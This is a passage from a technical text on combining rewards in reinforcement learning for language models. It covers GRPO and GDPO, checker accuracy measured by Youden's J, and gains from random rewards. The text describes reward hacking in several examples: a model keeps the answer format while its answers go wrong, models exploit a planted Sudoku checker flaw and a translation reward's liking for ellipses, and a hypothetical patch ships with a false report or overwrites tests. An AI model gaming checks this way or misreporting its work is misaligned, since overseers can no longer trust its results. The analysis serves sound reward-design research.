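| | Answers over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
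| CodeContests programming, 7 billion | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | Answers over the limit | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

GDPO matches or beats GRPO on every line, but in mathematics neither method made the models better at AIME. Both taught them to write much shorter answers, and GDPO lost less accuracy in doing so. In the smaller model's training, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. In coding, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests when there were three rewards. With only the test and length rewards, GDPO was ahead by 1.1 to 3.3 points on the four benchmarks.

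Other groups have found smaller or less consistent gains from GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards at once. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report an average gain of 2 percent on questions about images. GDPO looks like a modest improvement for some tasks.

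### Why an easy reward can win at any weight

In the mathematics runs, the smaller model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Stopping early is much easier to learn than solving contest problems. Liu and colleagues tried giving length a smaller weight when training the 7-billion-parameter model, but cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. The share rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

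If all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. But the attempts differ in length, so the model still learns about length. This happens more often when the main aim is harder.

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, so when attempts differ only in a length reward, the weight on that reward cancels out. Suppose four attempts all fail, and the first and last earn the length reward. The advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01, the same as if those two attempts had solved the problem.

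### The dark room

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly combining aims into one number can go. The main experiments use ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a language model completes tasks by typing commands. Success earns a reward of 10 and failure earns 0. Because successes are rare at first, Wang also gave the model a small bonus for predicting what it would observe next, a common way to give a model something to learn from at every step. The bonus could total at most 0.1 per attempt, one hundredth of the reward for success.

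With a model of 4 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO reached a success rate of 49.5 percent. Adding the bonus lowered the rate to 1 percent, and success still ended at 1 percent or less when the bonus was reduced to a third or a tenth of its size. The trained model predicted its observations perfectly but completed no tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which the brain tries to minimise surprise, namely why people don't just sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

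The cause is the cancellation described above. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ mainly in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences count as much as differences in success would. Training then favours predictable situations, so the model spends more time in them and fails more often. This produces more groups in which every attempt fails.

Wang tested several remedies. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation brought success back to 51.6 percent, but a model trained the same way without the bonus reached 52.6 percent, so the bonus still didn't help. Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6 percent. Normalising the rewards separately, in the style of GDPO, and capping the bonus's contribution prevented the collapse, but success reached only 31.2 percent, well below training without the bonus.

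Many of these figures come from a single training run. Wang's software also normalises individual steps instead of whole attempts, which allows much larger advantages than a group of four attempts could produce. The collapse could therefore be milder elsewhere. But the cancellation follows from simple algebra and applies wherever training divides by the standard deviation and a secondary reward supplies most of the variation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result, that the unavoidable noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

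Liu and colleagues tried dropping the division in tool calling, and the model never learned the required format, scoring 0 percent. A likely reason is that the format reward could change the total by only 1 point, while correctness could change it by 6. Since dividing can exaggerate a trivial reward and not dividing can make a necessary one too weak, a designer with several rewards needs to check how much each one varies within groups, especially in groups where nothing meets the main aim.

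### Choosing weights or paying in order

Plain weights suit aims that are similarly difficult and that the designer is willing to trade against each other at a fixed rate. The designer can check whether the worst output that meets the main aim still outscores the best output that doesn't. The seven coding rewards that Hu and colleagues use pass this check. A program that runs, fails a test and looks exactly like the reference solution can earn at most 0.70, while any program in the right format that passes all the tests earns at least 1.00. The ranking is therefore right, but an easier reward can still dominate early in training.

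Normalising each score separately suits scores in different units, such as a readability grade and a count of seconds. But the weights no longer set the trade-off the designer specified, because the gain in one aim needed to offset a loss in another changes from one group to the next.

When one aim clearly comes first, the designer can give the easier reward only to outputs that meet the harder aim. Liu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model its length point only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, higher than before training, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under this rule, changing the weight on length had a steady, predictable effect.

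This also helps when the designer wants longer answers. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a model that received a bonus for longer reasoning and learned to write coherent but useless filler before guessing. The researchers then gave the bonus only for correct answers.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a conditional reward to train a real bug-repair model at Microsoft Research. A repair that passes the tests earns 1 if the model wrote no more than $N$ tokens. If it wrote $n$ tokens and $n$ is larger than $N$, the reward is

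$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a repair that used twice the allowance would earn 0.93. Every failure earns 0, however short. Kim and colleagues also discard groups in which all the attempts pass or all fail, and they decide this before applying the length penalty. Length is therefore never the only thing that separates the attempts in a group, which rules out the dark-room problem for this penalty. They introduced the penalty partway through training, and it kept the model's output shorter without noticeably reducing success.

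The drawback of a conditional reward is that the model learns nothing about the secondary aim until it starts meeting the main one. If a model almost never fixes a bug, it will hardly ever receive a readability reward that depends on fixing bugs.

### Four patches under three rules

We can try both separate normalisation and conditional rewards on the four patches from the bug-repair example. Suppose the designer has yes-or-no checks for tests, readability and honesty. The patch that breaks the date display and the patch that changes nothing both fail the tests, but they leave readable code and come with accurate reports. The last three columns show the advantages under each rule, with equal weights and without GDPO's final rescaling.

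| Patch | Tests | Readable | Honest | Plain sum | Separate normalisation | Readability paid only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +2.15 | +1.73 |
| Breaks the date display | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 | −0.58 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 | −0.58 |
| Messy fix, false report | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −2.46 | −0.58 |

The plain sum doesn't discourage doing nothing, and separate normalisation slightly encourages it. Three of the four patches are readable and honest, so normalisation gives the one exception a large negative score and the others smaller positive scores. With the conditional rule, the totals are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and training reinforces only the clean repair.

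The designer might object that a messy fix should score higher than no fix. Doubling the weight on the tests changes the totals to 4, 1, 1 and 2. The messy fix then gets an advantage of zero, and the two failed patches get −0.82 each.

In this example, only the reward for readability depends on passing the tests. If the reward for honesty did too, the model would lose no reward by giving a false report about a failed repair, which is when the user most needs an accurate one. Rewarding honesty every time lets a model earn 1 by changing nothing and admitting it, but a working repair with an honest report earns at least 2, so the model still has an incentive to attempt the repair.

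### Constraints

Some aims are limits that the designer may not want to trade against anything. The strictest way to enforce them is to multiply the reward by a pass-or-fail check, so that any violation makes the total zero. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested this on a driving benchmark where a plan that causes a collision or leaves the road scores 0, however good it is otherwise. Training directly on that score lowered the model's performance on ordinary scenes from 0.651 to 0.612. A plan with one small violation and a plan that breaks every rule both score 0, so the model gets no credit for getting closer to compliance.

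Their alternative sets a target rate for each constraint, such as staying on the road in 99 percent of cases. During training, the penalty for violations increases while the model breaks the rule too often and decreases once the model is within the target. Combined with separate normalisation, this raised the driving score to 0.774. On school mathematics problems, they made correctness a constraint and brevity the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 88.7 percent right, against 76.8 percent with GDPO, though its answers were about twice as long.

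Adjustable penalties are also useful for limits on an average, which no fixed reward can express exactly. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a limit on average answer length, so answers to hard problems can use more tokens if answers to easy ones use fewer.

Even so, a model can miss its target. The driving model was meant to stay on the road 99 percent of the time, but it managed 92.8 percent in ordinary scenes and 83.0 percent in harder ones. For something that must never happen, such as deleting customers' data, taking away the model's access is safer than relying on a penalty. Similarly, if a patch tries to overwrite the tests, Kim and colleagues' software restores the originals before grading.

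### Leaving the choice to a person

The designer can also put off choosing a trade-off by training several models with different weights on the aims, measuring each model on every aim, and letting someone choose after seeing the results. This helps because people often don't know what trade-off they want until they know what is available.

Separate scores also reveal losses that a single benchmark would miss. Ye and colleagues tested a captioning model that another group had trained to write captions useful for answering questions. The model gained 12.6 points on a usefulness benchmark but lost 16.6 on an overall preference benchmark, and its captions became about three times as long.

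Trying many weights takes several training runs instead of one, plus somebody's time, and it may still not produce a good range of options. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this in a small game where a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Weighted sums with eleven different settings failed to find the compromises that lie below the line between more extreme options. The Chebyshev formula found several of them. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the scores separate while it learns, missed only one solution. But keeping a full set of trade-offs is much harder for a large language model than for a game this small.

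### Merging different people's preferences

So far a single designer has set the aims, but many rewards combine the judgements of many people. A reward model is a model trained to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, and it then acts as the checker. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

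Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer short reports and 40 prefer detailed ones. The reward model that best fits their comparisons scores short reports higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. That gap reflects the disagreement accurately, but a policy that maximises the reward will write short reports every time, even for the 40 who want detail. The comparisons also don't record how strongly anyone feels, so the scores would be the same even if the 60 barely cared and the 40 couldn't do their jobs without the details.

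Majority preferences can form a cycle. If one person ranks three reports A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no set of scores matches all three majorities. The best fit gives all the reports the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

Vamplew and colleagues treat any decision that affects several groups of people as having several objectives, so the remedies above apply here too. Liu and colleagues describe one version, which trains a separate model for each preference and merges the models when someone uses them. That can serve both the 40 people and the 60 if each user chooses the mix. When everyone has to share one result, such as a report for a whole team, somebody still has to decide how much each person's preference counts.

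## Testing whether the reward tracks the goal

A reward that combines several aims into one number is only as good as the checker behind each score. If the tests in the bug-repair example pass and fail at random, no choice of weights will help. To measure how closely a checker follows the goal, the designer can have a person label a sample of outputs good or bad and compare those labels with the checker's results.

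### A measure of relevance

A yes-or-no checker makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a bad output that it rewards, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that get the reward, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good outputs that don't. Statisticians combine the two in Youden's index, J:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

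Since 1 − FNR is the share of good outputs that earn the reward, J is also that share minus the share of bad outputs that earn it. A perfect checker has a J of 1. When J is 0, good and bad outputs are equally likely to earn the reward, and when J is negative, bad outputs are more likely to earn it.

A checker that accepts 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones has J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. A checker that accepts 90 percent of good and bad answers alike has J = 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0, so its verdicts are worthless. A designer who measures only accuracy may not notice. If 90 percent of the answers are good, the worthless checker is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time, and the useful one is right only 88 percent of the time.

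Raw agreement is just as misleading when most answers are wrong. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had a model answer contest problems several times and treated its most common answer as correct. On the AIME 2024 contest, the most common answer was right only 16.56 percent of the time, yet 71.71 percent of the resulting verdicts were right. Most attempts were wrong, and most of those also differed from the most common answer, so the checker correctly rejected them. But when the most common answer is wrong, the checker rewards that mistake and rejects any correct answer, so J for that question is negative.

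### Why J scales the learning signal

Suppose the checker's errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is good. With the other scores in its GRPO group held fixed, an output has advantage $A_1$ if it earns the reward and a lower advantage $A_0$ if it doesn't.

1. A good output earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR, so its expected advantage is $A_0 + (1 - \text{FNR})(A_1 - A_0)$.
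2. A bad output earns it with probability FPR, so its expected advantage is $A_0 + \text{FPR}\,(A_1 - A_0)$.
3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $J\,(A_1 - A_0)$.

The model learns from this difference to prefer good outputs. The difference would equal $A_1 - A_0$ with a perfect checker, and J is the fraction of that amount that remains when the checker makes errors.

The checker's errors also change the other scores in the group, and so change $A_1 - A_0$ itself. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large group this difference is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the outputs are good, the difference is 2 with a perfect checker and 1.22 with the checker that has a J of 0.6. If only 10 percent are good, it falls from 3.33 to 1.25, which is little more than a third. The same checker therefore reduces learning more on hard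 tasks, where good outputs are rare.

### Constant rewards

A constant reward has no effect under GRPO, because equal scores within a group give every attempt an advantage of zero. The same is true of a reward that varies only between questions, such as 1 for every attempt at a short bug report and 0 for every attempt at a long one, because GRPO compares only attempts at the same question.

A checker that accepts 90 percent of outputs at random also has a J of 0, but it does change the model. If outputs are sampled in groups of eight, 57 percent of the groups will contain both a pass and a failure, and each of those produces an update. The updates don't favour good outputs on average, but they don't cancel exactly in any finite run.

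### How often real checkers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. The table shows some of the rates it collects, with J calculated from each pair. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and a rubric is a list of marking criteria.

| Checker | Outputs checked | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that matches answers | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
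| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, because a rule may not treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Small differences in set-up have a large effect on this error. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers mathematically identical to the right one. On general science questions, rules accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers.

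Software tests more often err the other way and accept wrong programs, because they cover only some of the cases a program must handle. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3 percent of programs that a fuller set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the fuller tests made mistakes too. On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-repair benchmark, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed on 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled. That figure is the share of tasks with a gap in their tests, not the share of ordinary bad patches that pass, so it can't be used to calculate J. Adding tests doesn't always help. When language models wrote them, 61.9 percent were defective and rejected the correct patch.

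Multiple-choice questions produce false positives because a model can guess the right answer. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so if the designer wants sound reasoning, J can't be much above 0.5. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, found that the quality of the wrong option also matters. They trained models on two-option questions and tested them on ten-option questions. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B scored 39.87 percent when trained with the wrong option it was least likely to choose, and 46.98 percent with the one it was most likely to choose. An obviously wrong option lets a model find the right answer by elimination, so poor reasoning earns the reward more than half the time.

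### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues describe training as a competition between good and bad outputs. If $p$ is the share of the model's outputs that are bad, in the simplest case it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the training steps. Everything here except J is positive whenever the model produces some good outputs and some bad ones, so the sign of J decides the direction. If it is positive, bad outputs die out. If it is zero, there is only random drift, and if it is negative, bad outputs take over. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is zero when all the outputs are bad, because a model that never succeeds gives the checker nothing to reward.

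To test this, Rad and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
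| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. The length limit may explain part of the collapse at −0.1, because a deteriorating model can start writing answers that exceed the limit and automatically score 0, which lowers J further.

Rad and colleagues also predict that noise affects only the speed of learning, so that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed to reach the same performance. The experiment doesn't settle this, because all the noisy runs ended below the clean one and training stopped after two passes through the data. The prediction fails when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does. The model then reaches a balance point that depends on J, and further training doesn't close the gap.

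At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula suggests why. With 12.8 percent of programs good, J/σ is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives, because a rare reward counts for more after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. (With groups of eight the difference is smaller, but it points the same way.)

Other experiments also show that a low positive J can be enough for a model to learn. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500. The model reached 75.85 percent with clean rewards and learned nothing when they flipped half the rewards, which makes J zero.

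### Where J fails as a predictor

J doesn't account for which model is being trained. In the same experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4, twice the level at which the Qwen model had done well.

J also ignores how errors are arranged. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, Plesner and colleagues inverted every verdict in up to 15 percent of groups, and performance fell by less than 2 points. Inverting 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher. This is probably because a wholly inverted group misleads the model about one question, while scattered errors distort the comparison in many groups.

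The derivation assumed random errors, but real errors often depend on the question or the output. One checker wrongly rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent to the easiest quarter, so a single average would describe neither group. If the model can learn to trigger false positives, J may fall even if it starts high. The error rates can also change as the model improves. One checker without an answer key caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one.

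Training sometimes goes better than J predicts. Zhu and Kang replaced every answer in a training set with one of the model's own wrong answers. This should have made J negative and the model collapse, but the model lost only 9.8 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks, partly because 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. The most surprising exceptions come from rewards unrelated to the answer.

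### Models that improved on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO on a standard collection of problems, varying only the reward. After 300 steps they compared the results on MATH-500, where the model had scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
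| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss didn't depend on the output, so its J was exactly zero, but it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Changing the chance of a reward from 50 percent to 0.1, 30 or 70 percent changed how quickly the model improved, but the total improvement stayed roughly the same. At 0 percent the reward was constant and the model didn't change, as GRPO's formula implies.

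The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. The effect was also much weaker on new questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

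### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a standard limit on the size of GRPO's updates. Once an update has raised a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20 percent, training stops pushing it higher. A token with a probability of 0.8 can therefore rise to 0.96, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Because likely tokens have more room to rise, the effects of random rewards don't cancel out, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

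Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while working through a problem, though it couldn't run it. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 percent when they didn't. Training on spurious rewards amplified this helpful tendency, raising the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90. Accuracy also rose when Shao and colleagues encouraged code in other ways.

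Using code more often can't explain the whole gain. If answers with code had stayed as accurate as they were before training, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9 percent, but the model trained on random rewards scored about 70.8 percent.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They repeated the random-reward training and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than their training results because it compares only sizes, and under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero while a small bias from clipping can add up. In the training runs, the model often still improved without clipping, and performance sometimes fell when clipping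 was on. Clipping did make the model's outputs less varied, but accuracy could rise whether variety was falling or growing.

### Memorised test questions

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have been trained on the test questions. Wu and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question. The Qwen model completed 54.60 percent of them, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.80 percent. On a benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave steady gains. On this account, random rewards help the model recall answers already stored in it.

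*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this inside the model using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. As Qwen trained on wrong answers, the MATH-500 answers became less surprising to it, while the full text of questions and answers became more surprising, as we would expect if the model were memorising answers while its general grasp of language weakened. For Llama and OLMo, both became more surprising.

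They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time. This restored much of the improved accuracy up to layer 20, after which the effect dropped sharply. Turning certain neurons in that region up or down raised or lowered performance on the contaminated benchmarks but left general reasoning intact.

The weak point is how Yan and colleagues identified memorised questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so any question it had learned to solve properly would count as well. Memorisation also can't account for all the gains. The model improved slightly on LiveMathBench, a benchmark they consider free of leaks, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that training taught the model to set out its solutions better.

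### Properties of the starting model

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. That run had no clipping and broke down around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't gain in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also failed to improve when it trained on harder problems, even though it was the model with the memorised questions. The original Llama had memorised little of MATH-500, so the gain in the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs is evidence that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, though that version could have learned solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

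Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. With $n$ correct answers in a group of $G$, they calculate that random rewards lose $n(G-n)/G$ of the push that correct rewards would have given to correct answers. In a group of 16, the loss is 3 whether 12 answers are correct or only 4, so a stronger model doesn't always lose less. Even when it does, that explains only why random rewards might do it less harm, not why they would do any good.

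In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on. They took two versions of OLMo-2 from its original training, one from shortly before its developers switched to a more selective mix of text and one from shortly after. They then trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The difference between the versions can't come from which answers happened to earn a reward, so it must come from the model being trained. Neither version could have memorised the test answers, because the test used newly generated arithmetic problems.

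They also prove that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct. If the same training were run twice with the same coin tosses but different answer keys, both runs would produce the same model, because the training does not use the key. Any improvement must come from what the model already contains and from the prompts. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23 percent.

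These best runs need to be interpreted cautiously, because selecting them by test score reintroduces information from the answer key. The averages are much less impressive. For the version of OLMo-2 that responded best, random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve versions from the same period, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

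Memorisation is the best explanation for why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained so much more on old benchmarks than on new ones. The OLMo results show that a model can also improve without memorisation, if its earlier training has left it with abilities it doesn't reliably use. How random updates bring out those abilities is still unknown, and Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open. However it is resolved, a higher score after training gives a designer weak evidence that the reward was relevant.

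### A procedure for testing a reward

The designer must first decide what counts as good, because J depends on it. For the four bug-repair patches, if "good" means fixing the bug without causing damage, J is 1, because both good patches passed the tests and both bad ones failed. If it means an honest report, J is 1/3 − 1 = −0.67, because only one of the three honest patches passed, and so did the dishonest one. Four patches are far too few for an estimate, but the same calculation on a proper sample would show which aims the tests cover.

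A person then labels a sample of the model's own outputs without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample needs enough good outputs and enough bad ones, because the standard error of J depends on both:

$$\text{SE}(J) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_{\text{bad}}} + \frac{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{n_{\text{good}}}}$$

In a sample of 100 good and 100 bad outputs, a checker that accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones has a J (the difference between those two rates) of 0.6, give or take 0.11 (a 95 percent interval). In a sample of 90 good and 10 bad outputs, a checker that accepts 90 percent of both has a J of 0, give or take about 0.2, which is too wide a margin to rule out a modest signal. Estimating J separately for easy and hard tasks, and again later in training, is also useful.

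The next step is a control run in which a random number generator gives the reward as often as the real checker does, with everything else unchanged. The designer should run both versions several times and compare the averages. The control can be fairly short, since most of the spurious rewards that Shao and colleagues tried had a clear effect within 50 steps, though a smaller model took more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards.

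Tests of a reward also need to control for the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4 percent over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is prompted with a few worked examples or a request to reason step by step.

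Finally, the designer repeats the comparison with a model from another family and on a benchmark released after both models. Researchers often leave out the second family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| J is clearly above zero, and the real reward beats the control in both families and on the new benchmark | The reward is teaching the model something about the goal |
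| The interval for J includes zero | The sample is too small or the checker is irrelevant, so label more outputs before training |
| J is clearly below zero | The checker favours bad outputs, and more training is likely to make the model worse |
| The control gains as much as the real reward | The gain is not evidence for the reward, whatever J is |
| The real reward beats the control only on the old benchmark | The model may be recalling test questions |
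| The real reward beats the control in only one family | The benefit depends on that starting model |
| J is high, but the model doesn't improve | Good outputs may be too rare to reward, or the errors may not be random |

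## Recognising outputs that score well and are useless

A reward can match the goal closely on a labelled sample and still train a model to produce worthless work. This can happen because the sample contains what the model wrote before training, and training changes what it writes. The worthless outputs can be hard to spot because they are often fluent, tidy and complete.

### How useless work comes to look good

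After pre-training, a model can write grammatical sentences, plausible code and confident reports before it receives any reward, so its poor outputs rarely look poor. When the bug-repair model submits a patch that fixes nothing, the patch still has sensible variable names, and the model's report still reads like a programmer's.

GRPO reinforces every token of an output equally, so reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the high-scoring outputs have in common. If outputs with a certain phrase or layout score a little higher on average, that phrase or layout becomes more common, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

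A model's abilities share the same parameters, so a training step that raises the score can damage an ability that the reward doesn't measure. Later steps won't repair the damage unless the repair also raises the score. However, an unmeasured quality usually improves if it helps to earn the reward, and many training runs limit the losses by including a penalty for moving away from the original model.

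In one small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, trained on 100 school mathematics problems. The prompt asked it to reason step by step and put its final answer between two tags, but the reward depended only on the tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of outputs in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while the share with the right answer fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the change came within the first 20 steps. A reader who checked only the format of the final outputs would not have noticed that almost all the answers were wrong.

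Two companion runs changed only the reward. One rewarded any output that contained the right number, and the other combined this reward with the format reward, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| What the reward measured | Right format, before and after | Right answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

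In each of the first two runs, the quality that wasn't rewarded collapsed. When both qualities were rewarded, both improved, so the model could learn them together. The direction of the effect is what we would expect from the mechanism, but each row comes from a single run with a tiny model and a test of 50 questions, and a larger model might lose much less.

An unwanted pattern can take over even if it is very rare at the start. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* with a model that completed Sudoku grids. They trained a checker on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid, but deliberately included 500 invalid grids in the valid half. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in 7. The checker was right on 99.3 percent of a separate test set (a J of about 0.99), but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7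 that the researchers tried.

A model that had only imitated the grids labelled valid completed 74.7 percent of its Sudokus correctly. After reinforcement learning with the checker's score as the reward, about 85 percent of the outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15 percent were valid, but the average reward was above 0.8 out of 1. If the checker had still been as accurate as it was on the test set, a reward that high would have meant most of the grids were valid.

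Pang and colleagues planted that flaw, but they also found one that had arisen naturally. They trained a reward on errors that experts had marked in Chinese-to-English translations, and it scored an ellipsis ("...") close to the maximum. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis.

### What a low next-token loss achieves

Useless text can also score well in pre-training, where the score is the cross-entropy loss and lower is better. To lower this loss, a model has to learn spelling, grammar, program layout, the tone of news reports and many facts that writers repeat. It also learns roughly how likely each continuation is. All later training builds on these abilities, so a low loss is an achievement.

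Truth affects a language model's loss only through what people wrote. Suppose a web page gives a stranger's birthday, and the model has no information about this person. The model gets the lowest expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, for the date. But when it writes such a page itself, it states a specific date, which is wrong 364 times in 365. Admitting ignorance would have raised the loss, because the page's author wrote a date.

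Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a general result. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random plausible errors, in which a statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If there are far more possible errors than truths, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, then

$$\text{share of generated statements that are false} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{share of test statements misjudged}$$

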